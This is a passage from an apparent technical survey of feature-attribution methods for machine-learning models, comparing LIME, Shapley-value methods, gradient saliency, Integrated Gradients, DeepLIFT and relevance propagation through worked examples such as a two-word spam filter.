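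Conti and colleagues tested the hypothesis that sex and ticket class mattered most to a random forest that predicted who survived the Titanic. Of 50 passengers, LIME's weight of evidence for this hypothesis was positive infinity for 27 and positive but finite for the other 23. SHAP's was positive infinity for 23 and negative infinity for 27. These results don't show that LIME is more accurate, because the hypothesis came from historical knowledge and the forest may have relied on other features, such as age, for some passengers. Conti and colleagues also derive hypotheses from the average of a method's own runs, but this measures only consistency, so a method that returned the same wrong answer every time would get a perfect score.

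### LIME's objective

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to find a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input. LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) × (f(z) - g(z′))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over altered copies z of the input, which LIME makes by deleting random words from text or greying out random regions of images. The list z′ has a 1 for each word or region that remains and a 0 for each one that doesn't. The altered copies may not resemble real data, which causes problems for several methods.

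The function f gives the classifier's probability for one class, so explaining several classes requires a separate surrogate for each. The squared difference between f and the surrogate g penalises errors in the predicted probability. The weight π(z) = exp(-D² / σ²) makes errors count less as the distance D from the original input grows. The width σ, also called the bandwidth, controls how quickly the weight falls.

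The last term, Ω(g), keeps the explanation short. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, g is a weighted sum of at most K words or regions, and Ω is infinite for any longer sum. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients by least squares. A word missing from the explanation may therefore still affect the prediction, but too little to be selected.

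A LIME coefficient for a word estimates how much the word's presence raises the class probability, on average across the altered copies, with the other words held fixed in the surrogate. It is not a probability or the word's share of the prediction, and the coefficients need not add up to the change from a baseline. For numerical features, a coefficient's meaning also depends on LIME's settings. Patel (2026) explains in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME sorts each numerical feature into quartiles by default, so a coefficient for age describes the effect of being in a particular age group. With that option off, the coefficient is the change in probability per standard deviation of age.

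### The neighbourhood changes the answer

The spam filter has only four possible inputs, so we can fit the surrogate without sampling. We fit it twice to the probability of spam, allowing both words in the explanation each time. The first fit gives all four inputs equal weight, and the second uses only the three nearest to the message, leaving out the input with neither word.

| Inputs used | Coefficient of "free" | Coefficient of "winner" | Surrogate's value with both words | Surrogate's value with neither |
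|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.431 | 0.282 | 1.072 | 0.359 |
| Nearest three | 0.251 | 0.101 | 0.982 | 0.630 |
| True probability | | | 0.982 | 0.269 |

The first fit averages each word's effect over messages with and without the other word. It misses every true probability by 0.09 and gives the original message a probability above 1. The second fit matches its three inputs exactly, and its coefficients equal the occlusion scores, but it is badly wrong about a message with neither word. Each is the best linear fit for its own neighbourhood. If the target were the log-odds, both would give coefficients of 3 and 2, because the filter is linear in the log-odds.

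In practice, the bandwidth chooses between such answers. According to Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the weight in LIME's text version depends only on the fraction t of distinct words deleted:

π = exp( -(1 - √(1 - t))² / (2ν²) )

where ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. Deleting one of two words gives a weight of 0.50, and deleting both gives 0.0003. If each of the four inputs appears once, these weights reproduce the second fit almost exactly. A very large bandwidth makes the weights equal and reproduces the first.

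Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. In one restaurant review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that a slight change in bandwidth reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients for a random forest trained on German credit records. In an experiment with artificial data, Conti and colleagues found that LIME agreed better with the forest's own ranking of features when they narrowed the neighbourhood. They suggest that the forest's output curved too sharply for a linear fit over the default width.

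Random sampling adds further variation. Patel ran LIME five times for each of 120 people in a census dataset, explaining a random forest's probability that the person earned more than $50,000. Even with 5,000 altered copies per run, age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.4 percentage points between runs, about five times as much as with SHAP. The ranking of features was steadier, with a median correlation of 0.944 between runs. The linear surrogate's fit is a larger concern, because it typically explained only 54.5% of the weighted variation in the forest's output. Sorting the numerical features into quartiles raised this to about 62%, but it also changed the features the surrogate used.

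Mathematical analysis gives LIME some support. Garreau and von Luxburg showed in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that LIME's coefficients for a linear function are proportional to the function's slopes, although poor settings can make it miss important features. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the text version gives large coefficients to the words that decide the outcome of simple decision trees based on the presence of words. The default version for tabular data is less dependable. Garreau and von Luxburg found in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) that it can produce misleading artefacts for models that, like decision trees, divide the inputs into regions and give each region a constant output.

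### Eight methods as local approximations

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight common methods all fit a linear surrogate to the model around an input. They trace disagreements between methods to how each one chooses the neighbourhood and what the surrogate must match.

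| Method | Inputs used for the fit | What the surrogate matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The input plus vanishingly small random noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | The input plus random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × Input | The input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input multiplied by numbers from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
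| LIME | The input with random features set to zero, weighted by closeness | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | The input with random features set to zero, weighted by a formula from game theory | Outputs |
| Occlusion | The input with one feature at a time set to zero | Drops in output |

SmoothGrad illustrates the argument. A linear surrogate has the same slopes w everywhere, so we fit it to the model's slopes at many noisy copies of the input by minimising the average of ‖∇f - w‖². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero makes w the average of the model's gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline follows in the same way, except that we first multiply each slope by the feature's value.

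The account fits occlusion less closely, because occlusion's surrogate predicts the drop in output rather than the output itself. It also leaves out some popular methods, including Grad-CAM, because logit gradients can be arbitrary. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline backward through the network, is left out because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function.

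Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each surrogate of the chosen kind has a largest error over all inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest errors. The theorem is that however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood of that input is at least d.

The proof starts with the input where the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least d, because no surrogate has a largest error below d. We can then define a neighbourhood as the points on the straight line segment from the original input to that input. This neighbourhood contains the input with the largest error, so the explanation's largest error there is at least d.

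In the spam filter, any linear surrogate for the probability has an error of at least 0.090 on at least one of the four inputs. The surrogate fitted to the nearest three inputs matches the probability exactly on those three but is off by 0.361 for a message with neither word. For the log-odds, d is zero, so the theorem doesn't rule out an exact linear fit.

The theorem shows only that asking for the best explanation makes little sense until someone has specified where it must be accurate. The bad neighbourhood may not matter to users, because the line may lead far from the original input, to inputs that never occur in practice. The theorem also concerns the largest error, so an explanation could be accurate for almost every input in that neighbourhood. It gives no basis for choosing a neighbourhood or for deciding whether to explain a probability or a logit.

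To narrow the choice, Han and colleagues propose that a method should recover the model whenever the model is simple enough to serve as the surrogate. For a linear model with continuous features, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test because they return the model's weights. The other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so they recommend the first three for continuous data unless the others are modified. But multiplying by the value is a mistake only if the user wants the weights. Suppose a linear credit model gives income a weight of 2, and an applicant's income is 0.3 on the model's scale. The score rises by 2 for each unit of income, so the applicant's score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 higher than it would be if their income were zero on that scale.

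## What do Shapley-value methods divide among the features?

In the spam filter, the occlusion scores add up to 0.352, but removing both words lowers the probability by 0.713. Shapley-value methods remove this discrepancy. They start with no features, add them one at a time, and average each feature's effect over all possible orders. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

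As before, u(S) is the value function, which gives the target score when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d - |S| - 1)! / d! ] × [ u(S with i) - u(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, |S| is the number of features in S, and d is the total number of features. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

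In any order, each step starts at the score where the previous step ended, so the effects add up to the score with every feature known minus the score with none known. Averaging over the orders keeps that sum. Shapley values therefore divide the target score at the input minus the baseline score, and they always satisfy completeness.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) notes that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The first is completeness, which game theorists call efficiency. Symmetry requires equal values for two features that have the same effect when added to any set of other features. Nullity, or the dummy axiom, requires a value of zero for a feature that never changes u. Linearity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting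 Model Predictions*, derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. The main one is consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a feature's effect rises or stays the same for every set of other features, its attribution must not fall.

The spam filter has only two possible orders. The table shows how much each word raises the probability of spam when it arrives.

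| Order | "free" | "winner" |
|---|---|---|
| "free" arrives first | 0.612 | 0.101 |
| "winner" arrives first | 0.251 | 0.462 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.431 | 0.282 |

The averages add up to 0.713. Each word has a smaller effect when it is added second, because the sigmoid flattens as the probability approaches 1. The words therefore interact on the probability scale. The filter adds their effects in log-odds, where "free" contributes 3 and "winner" 2 in either order, so those are their Shapley values on that scale.

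### KernelSHAP

The number of sets doubles with every extra feature, so computing Shapley values directly soon becomes impractical. KernelSHAP instead fits a linear surrogate to the model's outputs for a sample of sets, as LIME does, but with different weights. Lundberg and Lee give a set of s features the weight

(d - 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d - s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the sets with these weights returns the Shapley values. LIME's weights do not, so its coefficients can violate completeness or consistency.

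In the spam filter, the surrogate must equal 0.269 for the empty message and 0.982 for the full one, so its two coefficients must add up to 0.713. But "free" alone raises the probability by 0.612 and "winner" alone by 0.462, and the sum of these is 0.361 too high. Least squares subtracts half of the excess from each, leaving coefficients of 0.431 for "free" and 0.282 for "winner".

The surrogate that gave all four inputs equal weight had the same coefficients but a different intercept. The coefficients match only because there are two features. Equal weights average a feature's effect over every combination of the other features. With one other word, there are just two combinations, and the Shapley formula also weights them equally. Suppose instead that a model has three features and returns 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature is added last in a third of the orders,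 so each Shapley value is 1/3. The equal-weight surrogate gives each feature a coefficient of 1/4, because adding the feature changes the output in only one of the four combinations of the other two. These coefficients add up to 3/4, while the output changes by 1.

### Interventional and conditional value functions

So far a missing word has meant a zero. SHAP more often averages the model's output over values from the data, and there are two ways to do this:

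interventional: u(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from all the data

conditional: u(S) = average of f(X) over the data in which X_S = x_S

Prediction difference analysis involved the same choice, between the overall frequency of "free" and its frequency among messages with "winner". Both value functions start from the model's average output, so they divide the same total. They also divide it in the same way if the features are independent.

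Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a simple model to show how the value functions differ. The model returns its first feature, x1, and ignores its second, x2. Each feature has probability 1/2 of being 1, and x2 is always a copy of x1. At the input (1, 1), the value functions are as follows.

| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
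|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The interventional Shapley values are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, while the conditional values are 0.25 each. The conditional version credits x2, which the model never uses, because knowing x2 tells us x1 and so changes the output we expect. The interventional version can't credit a feature the model ignores, because fixing that feature doesn't change the distribution of the other features, so the average output stays the same.

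The conditional result does not break the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns the value function u, not the model f, and knowing x2 changes u. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the uniqueness result therefore settles very little. It picks out one way to divide a given value function, but researchers have built many value functions from the same model.

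The choice can reverse the ranking of two features even when the model uses both. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, "free" appears in 20% of all messages and in 60% of those with "winner", and that "winner" appears in 10% of all messages. The average log-odds of spam are then -0.2, and the message with both words is 4.2 above the average. The interventional values are 2.4 for "free" and 1.8 for "winner", while the conditional values are 2.0 and 2.2. "Winner" ranks higher under the conditional values because it makes "free" much more likely, and so receives some of the credit for it.

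### True to the model or true to the data?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function. Because it was hard to estimate, they approximated it by assuming that the features were independent, which gives the interventional value function. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function is the right definition, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates make it worse. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of the causal relationships between the real-world quantities.

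Sundararajan and Najmi add a practical objection to the conditional version. If each of an input's values occurs nowhere else in the data, knowing any one of them identifies the input. The first feature added then gets the entire difference from the average output, and averaging over all orders gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model does. Data with continuous measurements often come close to this case. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of ten features, but the conditional values for the other seven were not zero. Treating similar values as equal reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

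A different weakness of the interventional version is that it combines feature values that may never occur together. In the example with the copied feature, it runs the model on x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. This input is off-distribution, so training did nothing to make the model's output there sensible.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that interventional and conditional Shapley values each answer a legitimate question. To test explanations of a model, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They then replaced each applicant's most important features, up to ten, with their population averages. The log-odds of default fell much further when they chose the features by interventional values than by conditional values. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model, changing a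 feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its interventional Shapley value. The test does show that an applicant who relies on conditional values can end up changing features that the model barely uses.

To test explanations of the data, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional values, because conditional values also gave credit to the dropped genes. An analyst could get some of the same benefit from interventional values by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights across correlated genes.

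The two camps also disagree about whether giving credit to an unused feature is a fault. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index some of the credit. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to detect bias, since a model can depend on a sensitive feature through others that correlate with it. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it a false alarm, because an auditor might conclude that the model uses a feature it does not. Either reading can be right if the auditor knows which value function produced the number. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the issue a source of controversy.

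### Log-odds, probabilities and decisions

Even with independent features, one model has several sets of Shapley values, because it has several outputs. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compares three outputs of a logistic regression: the log-odds, the probability, and a thresholded accept-or-reject decision.

In one of their examples, a bank accepts applicants whose log-odds are above zero. The log-odds are the sum of two features that each average zero, and the applicant has a value of 0.1 on both. On the log-odds scale, each feature gets 0.1. But if the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.05, Kumar and Chandran's formulas for the decision attribute 0.479 to the first feature and only 0.021 to the second. Knowing the first feature makes acceptance almost certain, because the second rarely lowers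 the log-odds by more than 0.1, whereas knowing only the second leaves the chance of acceptance close to 50%.

Log-odds and probability attributions can also differ in sign. If the average log-odds are 1 and an applicant is exactly average on both features, the log-odds attributions are zero but the probability attributions are positive. The probability attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's probability, 0.731, and the average probability over all applicants. That average is lower than 0.731 because the sigmoid flattens at the top, so unusually good applicants gain less probability than unusually bad ones lose.

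Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases to see how often this happens, using average log-odds of 1 and features with standard deviations of 2 and 1.

| Outputs compared | Opposite signs | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Probability and decision | 16.8% | 5.2% |
| Log-odds and decision | 23.9% | 10.8% |

The disagreement depends on how much the log-odds vary. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, the sigmoid is nearly straight over the range of the data, and the log-odds and probability attributions had opposite signs in 0.23% of cases. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, and the probability attributions almost always agreed with those for the decision. Kumar and Chandran advise analysts to explain whichever output they use.

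### Does the log-odds scale help when probabilities saturate?

When a probability is close to 1, a large loss of evidence may hardly change it. If the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8, the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) ran KernelSHAP on both scales to test whether log-odds give better explanations in such cases. It first limited every probability to between 0.0001 and 0.9999 to keep the log-odds finite.

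On 100 texts and six models, the scale made little difference. The audit deleted the words that each version ranked highest. Deleting the words chosen on the probability scale lowered the probability by 0.001 to 0.014 more than deleting those chosen on the log-odds scale, while the log-odds choices lowered the log-odds by about 1% more. Neither difference was statistically significant.

A clearer difference appeared when the audit planted rules in the models' instructions. An OR rule told a model to mark a medical note as urgent if it contained either of two code words, and an AND rule required both. On both scales, KernelSHAP nearly always ranked the code words highest. But it gives the two words similar credit under either rule, so it can't tell OR from AND. That takes a measure of interaction:

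u(both) - u(first only) - u(second only) + u(neither)

The result is negative when the words are redundant and positive when each needs the other. For the spam filter, it is zero in log-odds and -0.361 in probability, the same excess that KernelSHAP split. The audit averaged this quantity over sets of the other leading words and counted a success when the right words stood out with the right sign.

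| Planted rule | Success with probability | Success with log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words | 87.7% | 97.5% |
| Any of three words | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| Both of two words | 100% | 91.1% |

Log-odds helped with the OR rules because they spread out probabilities that were crowded near 1. They hurt with the AND rule because the probability is close to 0 until both words are present, and log-odds magnify noise near 0. A change from 0.0001 to 0.001 is negligible as a probability but adds 2.3 to the log-odds. The figures come from only 9 to 24 distinct cases per rule, repeated across the six models. Log-odds did not help on the OR rules for an ordinary language model with equally saturated outputs, so saturation alone may not explain the benefit.

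For some classifiers, log-odds are the natural scale because the features' effects add up exactly. A naive Bayes classifier treats the features as independent within each class, so its log-odds are the prior log-odds plus one weight of evidence per feature. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, use the resulting formula for a two-class model:

φ_m = w_m × [ log( P(x_m | class 1) / P(x_m | class 0) ) - the average of this logarithm over the data ]

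where w_m is a weight that some versions of the classifier give to feature m. No sampling or surrogate is necessary.

The earlier word contributes 2.08 to the log-odds when it is present and -0.46 when it is absent. It appears in 12% of messages, so its average contribution is -0.15. With a weight of 1, its Shapley value is 2.23 when present and -0.30 when absent. The value when present is slightly more than the word's weight of evidence because it is measured from the average contribution.

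Since the average is the same for every message, it cancels when we compare two messages. Lemaire and Clérot use this to prove that the distance between two inputs' lists of Shapley values equals the distance between their lists of log-odds contributions. Inputs that are close by this measure get similar predictions for similar reasons. With more than two classes, each class needs its own list of attributions, and the proof must also assume that the features are independent within the combined group of all the other classes.

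### Can a relevant feature get a value of zero?

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raised the more basic objection that a feature that decides the prediction can have a Shapley value of zero, while one that doesn't can have a larger value. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates this with a model that has two features and four equally likely inputs.

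| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | -0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. A feature is called relevant here if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Setting x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1 on its own, so a minimal set containing x1 doesn't need x2. Since x2 = 1 doesn't guarantee the output by itself, x2 belongs to no minimal set. So x1 is relevant and x2 is irrelevant.

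The value function is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only x1 known, 1.25 with only x2 known and 1 with both known. Learning x1 first raises the expected output by 0.25, and learning it second lowers the output by 0.25. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of these changes, which is zero. Learning x2 first raises the expected output by 0.5, and learning it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

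The scores satisfy all the axioms. Nullity requires a score of zero for any feature with no effect, but a feature that has an effect can also get zero. Here x1 gets zero because its two effects cancel when averaged, and x2 does influence the model, since it changes the output by 2 whenever x1 is 0. The objection does succeed against the common interpretation of Shapley values as a measure of influence. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) quotes earlier work that presents them this way, and points out that changing the prediction never requires changing an irrelevant feature. A user who takes zero to mean "unimportant" would overlook the one feature that could change this output.

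In another of their examples, Létoffé and colleagues compute Shapley values for the class number predicted by a classifier with three features and four classes, numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. The model predicts class 1 exactly when the first feature is 1, yet that feature gets zero. The problem comes from the target score, since class numbers are arbitrary labels and averaging them makes little sense. If the target score were 1 for class 1 and 0 for every other class, the first feature would get 0.5 and the others zero. But explaining a probability does not always prevent the cancellation. If we add 1 to every output in the table above and divide by 3, the outputs become valid probabilities and x1 still gets zero. Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models with the same problem.

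*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that the cause is averaging over all sets of features, including some sets that should not count. To fix this, Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the value function. Their u(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x1 then gets 1 and x2 gets 0. In general, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

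The repaired scores leave out the size of each effect. If the spam filter marks a message as spam when the probability exceeds one half, either word alone guarantees that decision, so "free" and "winner" get 0.5 each. These scores describe the decision reasonably, but they don't show that "free" raises the probability more.

For complex models, checking every possible input takes too long, so Létoffé and colleagues' tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. A set of features may then seem sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample. They compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the first few places. With SHAP's features ranked by absolute value, the average overlap ranged from 0.00 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that the two rankings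 have essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data but fair for several of the larger datasets. The comparison can't show which ranking is better, because SHAP divides the model's expected output among the features, while nuSHAP scores them by whether they help guarantee the prediction.

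## What do gradient-based methods measure?

Computing Shapley values takes many runs of the model. For a neural network, a single backward pass takes less computation and gives the slope of the target score for every feature at once. Gradient-based methods turn these slopes into attributions that measure either sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how fast the score changes when a feature of this input changes slightly. Contribution is how much of the change in the score between a baseline and this input is attributed to each feature.

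*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates the difference between sensitivity and contribution with a formula for an investor's capital in ten years: 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000, and most of the final capital comes from the first.

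### Slopes at a single input

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used the plain gradient of a probability. For a classifier with two classes, the attribution of feature i is

a_i = ∂p/∂x_i

where p is the probability of the positive class. With more classes, they differentiate the probability that the input does not belong to the predicted class, so a positive value means that raising the feature weakens the prediction. If a classifier returns only labels, they train a second classifier with smooth probabilities to imitate it, and differentiate that one.

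In one of their examples, a classifier uses four measurements to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species. Petal length and width had the largest slopes for both of the other species, but in opposite directions, since *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A single importance score for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference in direction.

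Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit z_c of the target class instead. Their saliency map gives each pixel the value

M = max over colour channels of |∂z_c/∂x|

A high value in the saliency map means that a small change to the pixel would change the logit a lot. "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" explains the preference for logits when describing a related technique, which generates an image that maximises a class's score. An image can raise the probability of a class merely by lowering the logits of the others, and the goal was an image that showed only the class in question. Because a class's logit ignores the other classes, features shared by all of them can look important, as the cat and dog example showed. Taking the absolute value makes evidence for the class look the same as evidence against it.

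Gradient maps of images often look noisy, because the slopes of a deep network can fluctuate sharply between nearly identical inputs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the noise by averaging the slopes at n randomly altered copies of the input:

a_i = (1/n) Σ_k ∂F(x + ε_k)/∂x_i

where F is the target score and each ε_k is random noise from a normal distribution. According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the maps were sharpest when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

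Sarpong and Commey point out that this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at each input is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that input. SmoothGrad therefore still measures sensitivity, but over a small neighbourhood. Some versions average the absolute values of the slopes instead, and the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

For the spam message with both words, the probability has slopes of 0.053 for "free" and 0.035 for "winner". With 15% noise, SmoothGrad gives 0.060 and 0.040. The method can average the output of any gradient method, so it has no target score of its own. *SmoothGrad* combined it with Integrated Gradients, for example, and found that the maps became more coherent. That finding is about how the maps look, so it doesn't show that they describe the model better.

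### Why slopes can miss a contribution

The slopes of 0.053 and 0.035 add up to 0.088, but the two words together raise the probability by 0.713. The sigmoid is almost flat when both words are present, which is called saturation, so the slopes at the message are a poor guide to how the probability got there.

In the extreme case, a feature that accounts for the entire score has a slope of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example F(x) = 1 - max(0, 1 - x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the score rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1, so its slope at x = 2 is zero. They argue that any attribution method should satisfy an axiom they call sensitivity, which plain gradients violate: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution.

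This objection applies only if we read slopes as contributions. Here the slope is correctly zero, because a small change to x would have no effect. A user who wants to know how easily a prediction could change needs that information.

Explaining the log-odds would avoid saturation in the spam filter, because their slopes are 3 and 2 for every message. But a network can also saturate before its final layer. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays level. If both inputs are 1, both slopes are zero. Occlusion also gives both inputs a score of zero, as it would for two redundant words.

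Gradient × input is a simple attempt to turn slopes into contributions:

a_i = x_i × ∂F/∂x_i

Gradient × input multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's value, so it implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Ancona and colleagues trace the method to an attempt to make attribution maps sharper. For a message that contains only "winner", the probability has a slope of 0.590 for "free", since adding that word would raise the probability a great deal. But gradient × input gives "free" zero, because an absent word has contributed nothing relative to an empty message.

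Gradient × input still uses the slope at the input as if it applied all the way from zero. For the message with both words, each feature equals 1, so gradient × input gives the same 0.053 and 0.035 as the plain gradient. It can also overstate a contribution, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' example of a neuron that computes max(0, x - 10). When x passes 10 by a tiny amount, the output is tiny, but the contribution assigned to x jumps from 0 to just over 10.

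### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to solve this problem. For any target score F, the formula given earlier for probabilities becomes

IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) ∫ ∂F/∂x_i dα

The integral in integrated gradients is the average slope along the straight line from the baseline x' to the input x, whose points are x' + α(x - x') for α from 0 to 1. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a target score between 0 and 1. In its translation example, the score is the probability of each output token.

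The proof of completeness takes three steps. Let g(α) = F(x' + α(x - x')) be the score along the line, so that g(0) is the baseline score and g(1) is the score at the input. By the chain rule,

g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i - x'_i) ∂F/∂x_i

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

F(x) - F(x') = Σ_i IG_i

The proof allows kinks, such as those in networks built from max(0, z), but not jumps, which is why Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model caused trouble.

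In the spam filter, both features rise together from 0 to 1 along the line from the empty message to the full one. The table shows how the slopes of the probability change along this line.

| α | Log-odds | Slope for "free" | Slope for "winner" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 | 0.590 | 0.393 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.590 | 0.393 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.315 | 0.210 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.136 | 0.090 |
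| 1 | 4 | 0.053 | 0.035 |

The average slopes over the whole line are 0.428 and 0.285, which add up to 0.713. The plain gradient uses only the bottom row, where the slopes are smallest. Integrated Gradients gives "free" an attribution eight times as large as the plain gradient does, because most of the rise in probability happens earlier on the line.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With five steps, the formula in Sundararajan and colleagues' paper uses the last five rows of the table and gives attributions of 0.369 and 0.246, which add up to 14% less than the correct total. With twenty steps, the total is about 3% too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct total, but they used 100 to 1,000 for the translation system. They advise users to compare this sum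 with the actual change in the score and to add steps if the two aren't close.

Attributions of this kind can expose faults in a model. In a network that predicted the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms received identical attributions despite being bonded to different atoms. They traced this to a design flaw that kept the network from properly combining information about atoms and bonds.

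### Passing contributions backward

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, also divides the change from a baseline, but it needs only one backward pass. It runs the network on the baseline and on the input, and records how much each neuron changes. It then works backward with "multipliers", which are contributions per unit of change. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For a nonlinear function of one number, the usual rule, called Rescale, sets

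multiplier = (change in output) / (change in input)

Multipliers combine across layers as slopes do in the chain rule. The target can be any output neuron.

In the spam filter, the log-odds rise by 5 and the probability rises by 0.713, so the sigmoid's multiplier is 0.713/5, or about 0.143. Multiplying this by the weights of 3 and 2 gives attributions of 0.428 and 0.285, the same as those from Integrated Gradients. In the network whose output levels off when the two inputs sum to 1, both methods give each input one half.

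The two methods can differ because DeepLIFT's answer depends on how a network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues call the absence of such dependence implementation invariance. Consider these two formulas:

max(0, max(0, x1) - 1 - max(0, x2))

max(0, max(0, x1 - 1) - max(0, x2))

The two formulas give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and -0.5 to the two inputs of the upper formula, but 2 and -1 to those of the lower one. Both pairs add up to the output of 1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and -0.5 for both formulas, because a function's gradients don't depend on how its formula is written.

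Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is an older backward method. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it to break an image classifier's prediction down into contributions from single pixels. It starts with the target score, which it calls relevance, and shares it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each one supplied:

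R_i = Σ_j [ x_i w_ij / (Σ_k x_k w_kj + b_j) ] × R_j

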